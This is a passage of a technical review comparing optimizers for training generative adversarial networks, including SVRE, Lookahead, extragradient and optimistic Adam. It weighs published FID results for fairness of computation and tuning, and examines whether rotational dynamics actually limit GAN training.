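MNIST is small enough to compute every gradient on the full dataset. SVRE improved about as much per update as full-batch extragradient training did, with far less computation. It also improved faster than extra-Adam for the same number of batch gradients, but all the methods ended with similar scores, so noise slowed training on this easy problem without limiting the final quality.

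Results on harder data were mixed. With small self-attention networks, replacing extra-Adam with SVRE lowered the FID from 39.95 to 24.01 on the SVHN digit photographs and from 89.40 to 75.60 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. On CIFAR-10, it raised the FID slightly, from 37.20 to 39.20.

The most striking result came from deeper ResNets, where every extra-Adam run collapsed. With one discriminator step per generator step, the best FID that extra-Adam reached on CIFAR-10 before collapsing was 24.91. Gradually lowering the learning rate improved this to 20.70, and switching to five discriminator steps improved it to 18.65. Even then, training diverged later on. Ordinary Adam diverged too. SVRE's inventors report that their own method never collapsed, although it took longer to converge. They also saved the best extra-Adam networks before the collapse and continued training them with SVRE. These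 are the best FIDs for the deep networks:

| Optimizer | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 21.70 | 5.66 |
| Extra-Adam | 18.65 | 5.14 |
| SVRE | 23.56 | 4.81 |
| SVRE from an extra-Adam checkpoint | 16.77 | 4.88 |

From a random start, SVRE was the best method on SVHN and the worst on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, SVRE used a constant step size while the versions of Adam it was compared with were carefully tuned, and it beat untuned extra-Adam, which scored 24.91. But the tuned versions are the relevant baseline for someone who wants good images.

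The checkpoint run is better evidence for the noise argument. Switching to SVRE just before extra-Adam failed lowered the networks' FID from 18.65 to 16.77. But the switch also removed Adam's rescaling and changed the step sizes. Isolating the effect of noise would require another run from that checkpoint, with SVRE's constant step size but ordinary mini-batch gradients. The CIFAR-10 continuation runs all used a single random seed. Gidel and colleagues had already reached almost the same FID, 16.78, by applying an EMA to extra-Adam, though with a different network and loss.

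Measurements of the gradients give some further support. Extra-Adam's collapses coincided with large swings in the discriminator's average squared gradient, which changed smoothly under SVRE. The swings might have caused the collapses, but a network that is already diverging would also produce erratic gradients.

Larger batches also seem to help adversarial training more than ordinary training. An eightfold increase in batch size greatly improved BigGAN, and it also cut the variance of each batch gradient to an eighth. The SVRE paper contrasts this improvement with a large study of single-network training, in which bigger batches brought only marginal gains, and with a report that variance reduction was ineffective for ordinary deep learning. The contrast fits well with the view that noise does more harm in adversarial training, although the BigGAN paper attributes the improvement to the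 greater variety of data in each batch.

### Stepping part of the way back

A year later, Chavdarova, Pagliardini and colleagues (2020), in *Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax*, proposed a much cheaper method. They adapted Lookahead, which Zhang and colleagues had introduced in 2019 for training a single network. The procedure saves the weights of both networks, runs k steps of any optimizer, and then moves both networks part of the way back towards the saved point. The next k steps start from there. If ω is the saved point and ω̃ is where the k steps end, the new saved point is

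$$\omega_{\text{new}}=\omega+\alpha(\tilde\omega-\omega)$$

with α between 0 and 1. The method requires no extra gradients and one extra copy of each network's weights. Unlike an EMA, which only changes the network that users evaluate, Lookahead puts the averaged weights back into training.

The xy game shows why this can help. Start at (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1 and take two simultaneous gradient steps. They lead to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2), further from the equilibrium than before. With α = 0.25, Lookahead keeps a quarter of this movement and ends at (0.9975, 0.05). The squared distance from equilibrium has fallen from 1 to 0.9975. The players have followed a curve around the equilibrium, and a straight line between two points on such a curve passes inside it. For any step size η, one round with k = 2 multiplies the squared distance by

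$$(1-\alpha\eta^2)^2+4\alpha^2\eta^2$$

which is below 1 when α is less than 2/(4 + η²). At η = 0.1 this limit is just under 0.499, so the usual choice of α = 0.5 narrowly fails with k = 2.

Larger values of k can do far better. The next table shows the factor by which one round multiplies the squared distance when α = 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. The last column shows the result for extragradient steps with the same number of gradients.

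| k | Lookahead | Extragradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00003 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 0.963 | 0.975 |
| 15 | 0.581 | 0.928 |
| 31 (half a turn) | 0.008 | 0.857 |
| 63 (a full turn) | 1.402 | 0.731 |

After half a turn, the players are on the opposite side of the equilibrium, and the point halfway back to their start is close to it. After a full turn, they are on the side where they started but further out, so moving halfway back doesn't help. Lookahead therefore works best when k matches the speed of the rotation. The xy game has only one speed, but a large network could rotate at many speeds at once, and no single k would suit them all.

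Lookahead can also work with small batches. In the game with 100 coordinates and no linear terms, suppose each step uses one data point. Over 3,100 plain gradient steps, each coordinate moves about 31 times, which takes it half a turn around the equilibrium. The number of moves varies by chance, but most coordinates still end up on the opposite side. Moving halfway back to the starting point then reduces the expected squared distance from the equilibrium to about 9% of its initial value. Extragradient steps using the same number of gradients increase it by about 16%.

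Chavdarova and colleagues tested the version with random linear terms, using batches of 1, 16 and 64 and tuning each optimizer separately. Only SVRE and Lookahead with plain gradient steps converged. Adam, extragradient and extra-Adam did not converge with small batches, even with an EMA of their weights. Lookahead's best values of k were large, from 450 for batches of 64 to 2,450 for batches of 1, which fits the idea that the players need many noisy steps to go around the equilibrium.

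### Lookahead on images

For the image experiments, Chavdarova and colleagues added Lookahead to alternating Adam and to extragradient with Adam. They trained ResNets for 500,000 iterations with five discriminator steps per generator step, a batch size of 128 and five random seeds. They fixed α at 0.5, and set k to 5 for Adam and 5,000 for extragradient. The scores below are FIDs. The last column is for an EMA of the saved points, excluding the steps between them.

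| Dataset | Base optimizer | No averaging | EMA | EMA of saved points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 16.74 ± 0.46 | 13.98 ± 0.47 | 12.67 ± 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | Extragradient | 15.25 ± 0.30 | 14.68 ± 0.30 | 13.39 ± 0.23 |
| SVHN | Adam | 3.87 ± 0.09 | 3.28 ± 0.09 | 3.21 ± 0.19 |
| SVHN | Extragradient | 3.20 ± 0.09 | 3.16 ± 0.14 | 3.15 ± 0.31 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | Adam | 14.37 ± 0.20 | 13.06 ± 0.20 | 12.53 ± 0.06 |
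| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | Extragradient | 14.53 ± 0.27 | 14.13 ± 0.23 | 14.09 ± 0.28 |

Without averaging, these scores beat those of the same optimizers without Lookahead on all three datasets; on CIFAR-10, for example, Adam alone had an FID of 21.37. Runs without Lookahead always diverged eventually, while runs with it diverged only a few times, and later. Nesting one Lookahead inside another, one with a small k and the other with a large k, made training even more stable.

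The table also shows that, with Lookahead, ordinary Adam did about as well as the extragradient version while using half the gradients per iteration. Without averaging, though, extragradient was clearly ahead on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. With an EMA of the saved points, Adam was ahead on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the two were level on SVHN.

The best single CIFAR-10 model had an FID of 12.19 without using class labels, compared with 14.73 for BigGAN, which used them. BigGAN had about 30 times as many parameters and trained on batches 16 times as large. However, BigGAN's score comes from another paper and a different network, so the comparison is weak evidence about the optimizers.

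It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from reducing noise, because Lookahead's averaging cancels noise while its step back counteracts rotation. Chavdarova and colleagues saw evidence of rotation. With a large k, image scores jumped each time the networks moved back towards the saved point, as they would if the networks had been circling a good solution. But averaging two noisy points around a good solution could also produce such a jump. Moving halfway back after every five steps also halves the networks' net movement when the gradients are steady, so part of the benefit might come from an effectively lower learning rate.

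### An explanation without noise

Pethick, Xie and Cevher (2023), in *Stable Nonconvex-Nonconcave Training via Linear Interpolation*, offered a theory of Lookahead in which noise plays little part. They start from a classical result about repeated averaging. Suppose that an update never takes the players further from a solution, even if it never brings them closer either. Moving only part of the way along each such update then converges to a solution. A pure rotation is the simplest case. If the k steps turn the players through an angle φ at a constant distance from equilibrium, Lookahead multiplies the squared distance by

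$$1-2\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-\cos\varphi)$$

This is below 1 unless the players have made a complete turn, and it is smallest at α = 0.5, which practitioners had already adopted. Extragradient steps meet the condition in every monotone game if the step size is small enough, so Lookahead with extragradient steps converges in those games.

Pethick and colleagues were more interested in games that are not monotone, where the gradient can point away from the solution. They allow this to a limited degree, by requiring that

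$$\big(F(\omega)-F(\omega')\big)^\top(\omega-\omega')\ge\rho\,\|F(\omega)-F(\omega')\|^2$$

for some ρ that may be negative. A monotone game satisfies this with ρ = 0. If ρ is too far below zero, even the extragradient method can cycle or diverge with exact gradients. They showed that Lookahead with k = 2 and plain gradient steps is exactly the average of a gradient step and a type of extragradient step, and that it converges for moderately negative ρ. With larger k it may not, and they give an example in which k = 2 converges and longer rounds fail. They therefore propose a version whose inner steps are themselves cautious extragradient steps, which converges for any k.

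In the theory behind Lookahead, instability comes from the shape of the loss, and most of the proofs assume exact gradients. The extension to noisy gradients needs batches that grow during training, which practitioners rarely use. The theory therefore shows that Lookahead could help a GAN even if noise were not the main problem, but it doesn't show which problem matters more in practice.

They also retested Lookahead on CIFAR-10 with nearly the same setup, but this time stopped each optimizer after the same number of gradient computations. One set of experiments used Adam with beta1 set to 0, five discriminator steps and five runs. Another used plain gradient steps, one discriminator step and three runs. The scores are the best FIDs reached during training.

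| Method | With Adam | With plain gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 21.04 ± 2.20 | 19.36 ± 0.08 |
| Extragradient | 18.23 ± 1.13 | 18.94 ± 0.60 |
| Lookahead | 17.63 ± 0.65 | 16.87 ± 0.18 |
| Lookahead and extragradient | 15.88 ± 0.67 | 16.91 ± 0.66 |

The results confirmed the benefit of Lookahead. Ordinary Adam diverged in all five runs, as it had in the earlier experiments, and Lookahead prevented this. The results only partly supported the claim that Lookahead makes the extragradient step unnecessary. Adding extragradient to Lookahead made no difference with plain gradient steps, but with Adam it lowered the FID by a further 1.75, even though the extragradient runs made only half as many updates.

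Both Lookahead papers used a variant of extragradient in their image experiments, in which each network responds to its opponent's trial weights but computes the gradient at its own starting weights. This variant is identical to standard extragradient in the xy game, because each player's gradient depends only on the opponent. The two differ in a GAN, and Pethick and colleagues report that the standard version performed poorly with the hinge loss. The Lookahead papers' results therefore don't carry over directly to the extra-Adam of Gidel and colleagues, who had tested it with Wasserstein losses.

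Theorists took up Lookahead more readily than practitioners did. The 2023 retest used small images and a ResNet design from 2018, so it doesn't show whether the method would help a modern GAN. Huang and colleagues could have tested this with R3GAN, but they used ordinary Adam throughout. Adding Lookahead to R3GAN would take one more copy of the weights and a few lines of code, so it would be one of the easiest experiments left to run on any of these methods.

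## Whether the gains survive equal computation and equal tuning

Extra-Adam beat ordinary Adam in about half of the published comparisons that give enough detail to score and clearly lost only one, but it often used twice as much computation. Where a newer method computed no more gradients than Adam, every clear win comes from one experiment, the ResNet that Gidel and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

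### Wins, ties and losses

A matched comparison uses the same network, data, loss and form of averaging for both optimizers. In the tables below, the newer method wins if its mean score is better than Adam's by more than the sum of the two reported spreads, loses if it is worse by more than that sum, and ties otherwise. With five runs on each side, this rule would produce a false win or loss in about 2% of comparisons between equally good and equally variable optimizers. A looser rule, requiring the gap to exceed only the larger of the two spreads, would do so in about 10%.

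Each row for Gidel and colleagues' experiments uses the better-scoring of their two Adam baselines, simultaneous or alternating. The DCGAN rows show Inception scores, where higher is better, and the ResNet rows show FIDs, where lower is better.

| Network and loss | Averaging | Better Adam baseline | Extra-Adam | Extra-Adam, from the past | Optimistic Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, WGAN | None | 6.05 ± 0.12 | 6.38 ± 0.09, win | 5.98 ± 0.15, tie | 5.74 ± 0.10, loss |
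| DCGAN, WGAN | Uniform | 5.85 ± 0.16 | 6.38 ± 0.20, win | 6.07 ± 0.19, tie | 5.80 ± 0.08, tie |
| DCGAN, WGAN | EMA | 6.08 ± 0.10 | 6.37 ± 0.08, win | 6.01 ± 0.11, tie | 5.78 ± 0.05, loss |
| DCGAN, WGAN-GP | None | 6.25 ± 0.05 | 6.22 ± 0.04, tie | 6.27 ± 0.06, tie | Not reported |
| DCGAN, WGAN-GP | Uniform | 6.51 ± 0.05 | 6.35 ± 0.05, loss | 6.23 ± 0.13, loss | Not reported |
| ResNet, WGAN-GP | None | 21.65 ± 0.66 | 19.42 ± 0.15, win | 19.95 ± 0.38, win | 18.88 ± 0.55, win |
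| ResNet, WGAN-GP | Uniform | 19.91 ± 0.43 | 18.13 ± 0.51, win | 22.45 ± 0.93, loss | 21.23 ± 1.19, tie |
| ResNet, WGAN-GP | EMA | 20.69 ± 0.37 | 16.78 ± 0.21, win | 17.85 ± 0.40, win | 16.91 ± 0.32, win |

The results depend heavily on the network and the loss. Optimistic Adam was the best optimizer on the ResNet without averaging, but it did worse than simultaneous Adam on the WGAN with clipped weights. On the small network with a gradient penalty, no newer method won, and alternating Adam with a uniform average had the best score. Scoring the ResNet by Inception score instead of FID would change two conclusions, both under uniform averaging and both in favour of the newer methods.

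Two later groups compared Adam with a variant of extra-Adam while testing Lookahead. All of their scores below are FIDs.

| Experiment | Averaging | Adam | Extragradient with Adam | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chavdarova and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | None | 21.37 ± 1.60 | 18.49 ± 0.99 | Win |
| CIFAR-10 | EMA | 16.92 ± 1.16 | 15.47 ± 1.82 | Tie |
| SVHN | None | 7.84 ± 1.21 | 4.08 ± 0.11 | Win |
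| SVHN | EMA | 6.83 ± 2.88 | 3.22 ± 0.09 | Win |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | None | 15.63 ± 0.46 | 15.48 ± 0.44 | Tie |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | EMA | 14.16 ± 0.27 | 14.15 ± 0.63 | Tie |
| MNIST | None | 0.094 ± 0.006 | 0.094 ± 0.013 | Tie |
| MNIST | EMA | 0.031 ± 0.002 | 0.032 ± 0.003 | Tie |
| Pethick and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Best score in training | 21.04 ± 2.20 | 18.23 ± 1.13 | Tie |

Across both tables, extra-Adam and its variant have nine wins, seven ties and one loss. Extrapolation from the past has two wins, four ties and two losses, and optimistic Adam has two wins, two ties and two losses. The looser rule would change only three of the 31 verdicts, turning two ties into wins and one tie into a loss.

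These totals overstate the amount of evidence, because rows that differ only in averaging come from the same training runs. It is fairer to count each experiment once, using each optimizer's best form of averaging. Extra-Adam then has three wins, four ties and one loss in eight experiments.

The tables also leave out experiments reported mainly as curves. The newer methods did better in those by Daskalakis, Mertikopoulos, Liu and their colleagues, while Adam did better in Mishchenko and colleagues' test on Fashion-MNIST.

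Extra-Adam had six wins, one tie and one loss in its inventors' experiments, but three wins and six ties in the two later papers. The later groups had less reason to favor either optimizer, since both were baselines for Lookahead. Bias could explain the difference, but so could the later tests' other datasets and larger spreads. On CIFAR-10 without Lookahead or an EMA, the extragradient step lowered FID by 2.9 and 2.8 in the later papers, slightly more than the 2.2 that extra-Adam's inventors had found. Chavdarova and colleagues thank Berard, one of those inventors, for sharing code, so the replications were not completely independent.

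### Counting gradient evaluations

The next table shows the number of gradient evaluations per generator update in each kind of comparison.

| Comparison | Adam | Newer method | Effect of counting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous Adam and optimistic Adam | 2 | 2 | None |
| Simultaneous Adam and extra-Adam | 2 | 4 | Weakens a win |
| Alternating Adam and optimistic Adam | 6 | 2 | Strengthens a win |
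| Alternating Adam and extra-Adam | 6 | 4 | Strengthens a win |
| Adam and extragradient, both with five discriminator steps | 6 | 12 | Weakens a win |

In Gidel and colleagues' experiments, 500,000 generator updates required one million gradient evaluations with simultaneous Adam, optimistic Adam or extrapolation from the past, two million with extra-Adam, and three million with alternating Adam.

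The objection that the newer method computed more gradients than Adam applies to 11 of the 31 comparisons. These are extra-Adam's three wins on the clipped WGAN, where the better baseline was simultaneous Adam, and all eight comparisons by Chavdarova and colleagues. In the other 20, the newer method computed no more gradients than Adam. It won seven, tied eight and lost five, and all seven wins came from the ResNet experiment.

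On the clipped WGAN, the two newer methods that used as many gradient evaluations as simultaneous Adam tied with it or scored lower. Extra-Adam scored 0.33 higher than simultaneous Adam but used twice as many evaluations. Adam might have made up some of that difference with another million evaluations, unless its score had already peaked.

Extra updates probably would not have helped Adam on SVHN, because its runs diverged and had passed their best scores before the end. Chavdarova and colleagues did not test other uses of the same computation, such as batches of 256 images instead of 128. Pethick and colleagues did equalise the number of gradients in their comparison on CIFAR-10, and extragradient still led by 2.8 points, but the runs varied too much for this report to count that as a win.

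The case against extragradient is clearest on ImageNet and MNIST, where it doubled the computation and left the scores unchanged. Chavdarova and colleagues also tested unrolling, an older look-ahead method that simulates several of the opposing network's future steps. On CIFAR-10 it reached an FID of 21.04, about the same as Adam's 21.37, but needed much more computation.

An optimizer that only matches another's score can also have a practical advantage if it needs fewer gradient evaluations. On the DCGAN with a gradient penalty and no averaging, extrapolation from the past scored 6.27 with two evaluations per generator update, while alternating Adam scored 6.25 with six. Extra-Adam scored lower than Adam only in the same set-up with averaging, where it used a third fewer gradients.

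A gradient evaluation is only a rough unit of cost, since the two networks differ in size and the gradient penalty adds work for the discriminator. Suppose that a discriminator evaluation costs c times as much as a generator evaluation. One generator update then costs

$$2c+2 \quad\text{with extra-Adam}, \qquad 5c+1 \quad\text{with alternating Adam}$$

Extra-Adam takes less computation than this baseline whenever c is above one third. With a gradient penalty, c may well exceed 1, and extra-Adam then saves more computation than the simple count of four against six implies.

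That baseline, however, used a lot of computation per generator update. Gidel and colleagues report no GAN scores for alternating Adam with one or two discriminator steps, which would need two or three evaluations per generator update. Brock and colleagues found that two discriminator steps worked best for BigGAN. In the ResNet experiment, extra-Adam therefore beat one version of Adam that needs many evaluations per generator update and another that needs few, but a version in between might have done better than either.

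### Separating averaging from extrapolation

The best published scores for extra-Adam come from using both an extragradient step and weight averaging. Averaging can also be applied to a network trained with ordinary Adam, so the table shows FIDs for each combination to separate the two effects.

| Experiment | Adam | Adam with EMA | Extragradient | Extragradient with EMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidel and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 21.65 | 20.69 | 19.42 | 16.78 |
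| Chavdarova and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 21.37 | 16.92 | 18.49 | 15.47 |
| SVHN | 7.84 | 6.83 | 4.08 | 3.22 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 15.63 | 14.16 | 15.48 | 14.15 |
| MNIST | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.032 |

In the first row, switching from plain alternating Adam to extra-Adam with an EMA lowers FID by 4.87. Averaging alone accounts for 0.96 of this and extrapolation alone for 2.23. The remaining 1.68 appears only when the two are combined. If each gets half of that joint effect, extrapolation accounts for about 63% of the improvement and averaging for 37%.

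How the gain divides between averaging and extrapolation depends on the measure and the form of averaging. With a uniform average, the two together raise the Inception score by 0.90, from 7.57 to 8.47. Averaging alone raises it by 0.44 and extrapolation alone by 0.33, so averaging contributes slightly more.

In this experiment, the EMA lowered FID by 2.64 for extra-Adam and by 0.96 for Adam. This is surprising, because if extrapolation had stopped the networks from circling, averaging should have had less motion to remove. One possible explanation is that extra-Adam ran at learning rates 2.5 times as high, and larger steps leave more noise in the weights.

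Chavdarova and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the EMA lowered FID by 4.45 with Adam and by 3.02 with extragradient, so the benefits of averaging and extrapolation partly overlapped. Averaging alone also helped more than extrapolation alone on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, but not on SVHN. Adam's runs with an EMA varied widely on SVHN, with a spread of 2.88, and averaging helps little once the weights have diverged.

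These results suggest that builders should try averaging first, since it needs no extra gradients. In the later experiments, Adam with an EMA and no extragradient step had an FID of 16.92 on CIFAR-10. This beat extragradient without averaging and roughly matched extra-Adam's best score in the original paper, 16.78. The two papers used different networks and losses, so this doesn't show that Adam is as good as extra-Adam.

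### Tuning on each side

Gidel and colleagues fixed beta1 at 0.5 for every optimizer, so their search left out Adam with beta1 at 0, the original WGAN-GP setting. That baseline is needed to test whether optimism improves on well-tuned Adam, especially because optimistic Adam with beta1 at 0.5 makes nearly the same updates as Adam without momentum.

That near-equivalence could explain optimistic Adam's success on the ResNet, but it would also imply that removing momentum hurt the clipped WGAN, where optimistic Adam scored 0.31 below simultaneous Adam. Arjovsky and colleagues had instead found that momentum could make such WGANs unstable. Either the effect of momentum varies a lot between networks, or the equivalence is not close enough to explain both results.

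The concern is smaller for extra-Adam. Pethick and colleagues set beta1 to 0 for both optimizers in their Adam experiments, and extragradient still had the better average score.

The original study's learning rates raise another question, because extra-Adam's differ from those of the other four optimizers. In each of the three set-ups listed in the appendix, simultaneous Adam, alternating Adam, optimistic Adam and the version that extrapolates from the past share one pair of learning rates. Extra-Adam's rates are 2.5 times as high in two set-ups and five times as high in the third.

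Separate searches could have led to the same values, particularly on a coarse grid. Matching values are still odd for the two versions of Adam, because alternating Adam takes five discriminator steps for each one that simultaneous Adam takes. At the same learning rate, its discriminator can move up to five times as far between generator updates. A finer search might have found a better balance for alternating or optimistic Adam.

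The Adam baselines were probably not badly broken. Without Lookahead or an EMA, Adam's best FIDs on CIFAR-10 were 21.65, 21.37 and 21.04 in the three papers, close to the 21.7 published earlier in the original spectral normalization paper. This agreement does not show that any group found Adam's best settings, since all of them worked with similar networks and may have used similar defaults.

Small changes in settings can matter more than the choice of optimizer. In the SVRE experiments, more discriminator steps improved extra-Adam's best FID on CIFAR-10 by more than six points, over twice the usual gap between Adam and extra-Adam on that dataset. Tuning one optimizer slightly better than the other can therefore easily make the wrong one look better.

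Most of these studies also report the best score in each run, which probably favours Adam because it was usually the less stable optimizer. If the FIDs of 100 checkpoints vary randomly around the same average, the lowest will be about 2.5 standard deviations below it. An optimizer whose scores have a standard deviation of one FID point would therefore gain about 1.5 points more from this selection than one with a standard deviation of 0.4. The real effect would be smaller because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other.

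Five runs per optimizer are enough to detect the gap on the ResNet, but not smaller gaps. On CIFAR-10 with an EMA, Chavdarova and colleagues found a difference of 1.45 points, with spreads of 1.16 and 1.82. If those spreads are typical, a new experiment would need about 18 runs per optimizer for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size at the 5% significance level. Only Daskalakis and colleagues made an image comparison with that many runs.

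### The newer methods against each other

Ene and Nguyen (2020), in *Adaptive and Universal Algorithms for Variational Inequalities with Optimal Convergence*, ran the fairest comparison of the newer methods, but they did not include ordinary Adam. They used the published code of Gidel and colleagues to train the same ResNet with the WGAN-GP loss on CIFAR-10. Each optimizer had 100,000 gradient evaluations for the generator, so extra-Adam made half as many updates as the others. They tried the same two pairs of learning rates for each optimizer and scored the final weights in five runs.

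Their own method, AdaPEG-Adam, closely resembles optimistic Adam. The main difference is that its denominator averages the square of the gradient's latest change instead of the square of the gradient.

| Optimizer | Generator updates | Final FID |
|---|---|---|
| Extra-Adam | 50,000 | 33.65 ± 2.05 |
| Optimistic Adam | 100,000 | 29.35 ± 3.28 |
| AdaPEG-Adam | 100,000 | 32.08 ± 1.95 |

Ene and Nguyen consider the three scores similar, given their spreads, and they are also ties under the rule used above. A t-test on the means and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.04 in favour of optimistic Adam over extra-Adam, but this is only weak evidence of a difference because there are three pairs of optimizers to compare. Still, optimistic Adam also scored slightly better than extra-Adam on this network in the original study when neither used averaging.

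All three optimizers did best at the higher pair of learning rates, which Gidel and colleagues had used only for extra-Adam. Optimistic Adam's learning rates may therefore have been too low in the original study. Or the higher rates may help only in short runs, since the original experiments lasted five times as long for optimistic Adam and ten times as long for extra-Adam.

The short runs and the use of final weights also help explain why these FIDs are 10 to 14 points worse than the original ones. Someone with a small budget may care more about scores like these than about the best checkpoint of a very long run, but the experiment can't show whether they should switch from Adam because it included no runs of ordinary Adam. Five such runs would have added roughly 30 hours, since training one model took about three hours on a single consumer graphics card and computing its FID took about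 three more.

Ene and Nguyen also compared methods that use one gradient per step with methods that use two, on bilinear games in which each player controlled 100 variables. Some tests used exact gradients, and others used batches of 16 from a set of 100 random matrices. In every test, the one-gradient versions did as well as or better than their two-gradient counterparts. Together with the GAN scores, this suggests that an optimistic step is the better starting point for anyone trying a newer method.

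### GAN tests in recent optimizer papers

Papers proposing new optimizers for adversarial training still test them on GANs, but do not always compare them with earlier methods. In *Limited Memory LRSGA Optimizer to Competitive Optimization*, Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2025) propose a way to cancel the rotating part of the players' motion. They cite the optimistic and extragradient methods as earlier remedies for cycling, but describe their GAN experiments, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, as a comparison with Adam. They report FIDs up to 30% lower than Adam's with a similar amount of computation.

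An extragradient baseline would be especially informative here, because the two methods are closely related. The new optimizer is a memory-saving version of symplectic gradient adjustment, which uses the step

$$\omega_{t+1}=\omega_t-\eta\,(I-\tau A)\,F(\omega_t)$$

where A is the part of the gradient's derivative that produces rotation, I is the identity matrix and τ sets the strength of the correction. In the xy game, the correction changes the gradient from (y, −x) to (y + τx, −x + τy), which adds a pull towards zero. At its trial point, an extragradient step uses the gradient (y + ηx, −x + ηy). The two methods are therefore identical in this game when τ equals η. They differ in a real GAN, but a comparison with Adam alone does not show whether the new method improves on the one from 1976.

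Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used more baselines in *Orthogonal Updates for the Win*. Their method builds on Muon, an optimizer for large language models that adjusts each matrix of updates to move the weights equally in every direction. They compared it with plain gradient steps, two adaptive methods for two-player problems, a two-player version of Muon, and AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights at each step. They tuned each baseline's step size over four powers of ten and then on a finer grid. Their methods had the highest Inception scores throughout training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

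Zhai and colleagues included no optimistic or extragradient method among their baselines, even though they say they took some of their GAN settings from the paper that introduced optimistic Adam. Optimistic Adam would have been easy to add, since it needs the same number of gradients per update as AdamW. The test was also small, with four layers in each network and 8,000 images for each Inception score instead of the recommended 50,000. The gradient penalty had a weight of 0.0001, compared with 10 in the original WGAN-GP paper, so it may have done little to limit the discriminator's slope.

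## Whether circling is what limits real networks

An optimizer that stops circling can help only if circling is limiting training. Image scores are not enough to determine this, because many other things affect them. A few groups therefore studied how the weights move, and others asked why Adam does so well in games without correcting for circling.

### Reading rotation from eigenvalues

Near a point ω* where both players' gradients are zero, the joint gradient F is approximately linear:

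$$F(\omega)\approx J(\omega-\omega^*)$$

The matrix J, known as the Jacobian, records how each player's gradient changes with every weight of either player. Each of its eigenvalues, λ = a + ib, describes one pattern of motion that develops independently of the others. A simultaneous gradient step of size η multiplies the squared size of that pattern by

$$|1-\eta\lambda|^2=(1-\eta a)^2+\eta^2b^2$$

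The imaginary part b is the speed of rotation. It is always zero when a single network minimises a single loss, because J is then symmetric. The real part a is the pull towards ω*, or the push away from it if a is negative. If every real part is positive, ω* is stable and small enough steps converge to it, but a single negative real part makes it unstable. In the xy game the eigenvalues are ±i, so there is rotation but no pull or push. Some papers reverse the signs. Huang and colleagues, for example, use the direction of the step instead of the gradient, so their stable points have negative real parts.

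How much rotation slows training depends on the size of the rotation b relative to the pull a. The steps converge only if the step size η is below 2a/(a² + b²), and even the best η leaves a fraction b²/(a² + b²) of the squared distance after each step. Each step therefore removes half of the squared distance if b equals a, but only about 1% if b is ten times a. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this limit in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*. Finding eigenvalues with imaginary parts in a real GAN is therefore not enough to show that circling limits its training.

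### Rotation in trained GANs

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for rotation in working GANs. They used WGAN-GP and the original GAN with Goodfellow and colleagues' modified generator loss. They trained each on numbers from two Gaussian clusters, on the MNIST digits and, with a ResNet, on CIFAR-10. For each GAN, they computed the largest eigenvalues of J at the best weights found in training.

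They also devised a test that takes less compute, the path-angle, which needs only gradients. It follows a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones and slightly beyond, and records the cosine of the angle between the line and the joint gradient. If the dynamics only pull the weights toward a stationary point, the cosine changes sign at the end point. If they only rotate the weights around it, the cosine stays near zero except for a bump close to the end, because the end point is never exactly the stationary point.

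All six GANs showed the bump, and most also showed a sign change. On CIFAR-10 the cosines were only a few thousandths with the original loss and a few ten-thousandths with WGAN-GP. Two unrelated directions in a space of a million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.001, so the eigenvalues are stronger evidence. Most of the end points were stable, and their eigenvalues had large imaginary parts.

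The balance between rotation and pull varied with the loss. With the original loss, the complex eigenvalues clustered near the imaginary axis, whereas WGAN-GP tended to spread them towards larger real parts. In the CIFAR-10 plots, the real parts extend to hundreds and the imaginary parts to about a thousand with the original loss. With WGAN-GP, the real parts extend to hundreds of thousands and the imaginary parts to several hundred. These plots combine the start and end of training, so they give only a rough idea of scale. Still, extra-Adam had its clearest wins with WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10, where rotation seems to have been weak relative to the strongest pull. This would be surprising if extra-Adam won by stopping rotation, although smaller eigenvalues that the calculation left out could be more rotational.

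Berard and colleagues saw very similar patterns with Adam and extra-Adam. On MNIST, extra-Adam's Inception score was 8.97 against Adam's 8.95 with the original loss, and 9.46 against 9.30 with WGAN-GP. These extra-Adam runs used a beta1 of 0.9, a setting at which it spirals outward in the xy game. If it still settled near stable points, the networks' own dynamics must have contributed substantially to that result. One CIFAR-10 run with Adam ended at an unstable point.

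All these measurements are limited because their eigenvalues describe plain gradient steps. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a different number, which changes both the rotation and the pull during training.

### Good generators away from equilibrium

The same study found that the good generators were not at Nash equilibria. The Hessian of the generator's loss with respect to its own parameters always had significant negative eigenvalues, so the generator was at a saddle point and could have lowered its loss even with the discriminator held fixed.

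A variant of the xy game shows how such a point can be stable. Let the first player minimise, and the second maximise,

$$xy-0.05x^2-0.25y^2$$

If y stays at zero, the first player gains by moving x away from zero in either direction. But once x moves, y moves too, and the xy term pushes x back toward zero. The eigenvalues are 0.2 ± 0.95i, so both players spiral in to zero. Without the xy term, x would keep moving away from zero. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle that rotates fast enough to keep the ball from rolling off.

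The interaction that causes rotation can also hold a good solution in place, so rotation is not purely an obstacle. These generators also did well without reaching an equilibrium, which weakens the theoretical case for the new optimizers, because that case rests on proofs that these optimizers reach one.

Jelassi and colleagues found that a good generator may not need to be near a stationary point. They trained a DCGAN on CIFAR-10 with Adam and varied the ratio of the discriminator's learning rate to the generator's. The best models had ratios between 0.1 and 1, and their gradients stayed about as large as at the start of training. Much higher ratios brought the networks closer to an equilibrium but produced worse images. Berard and colleagues found fairly small gradients near their best weights, so the two studies disagree about how close good GANs get to a stationary point. Both studies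 undermine the assumption that better convergence produces better images.

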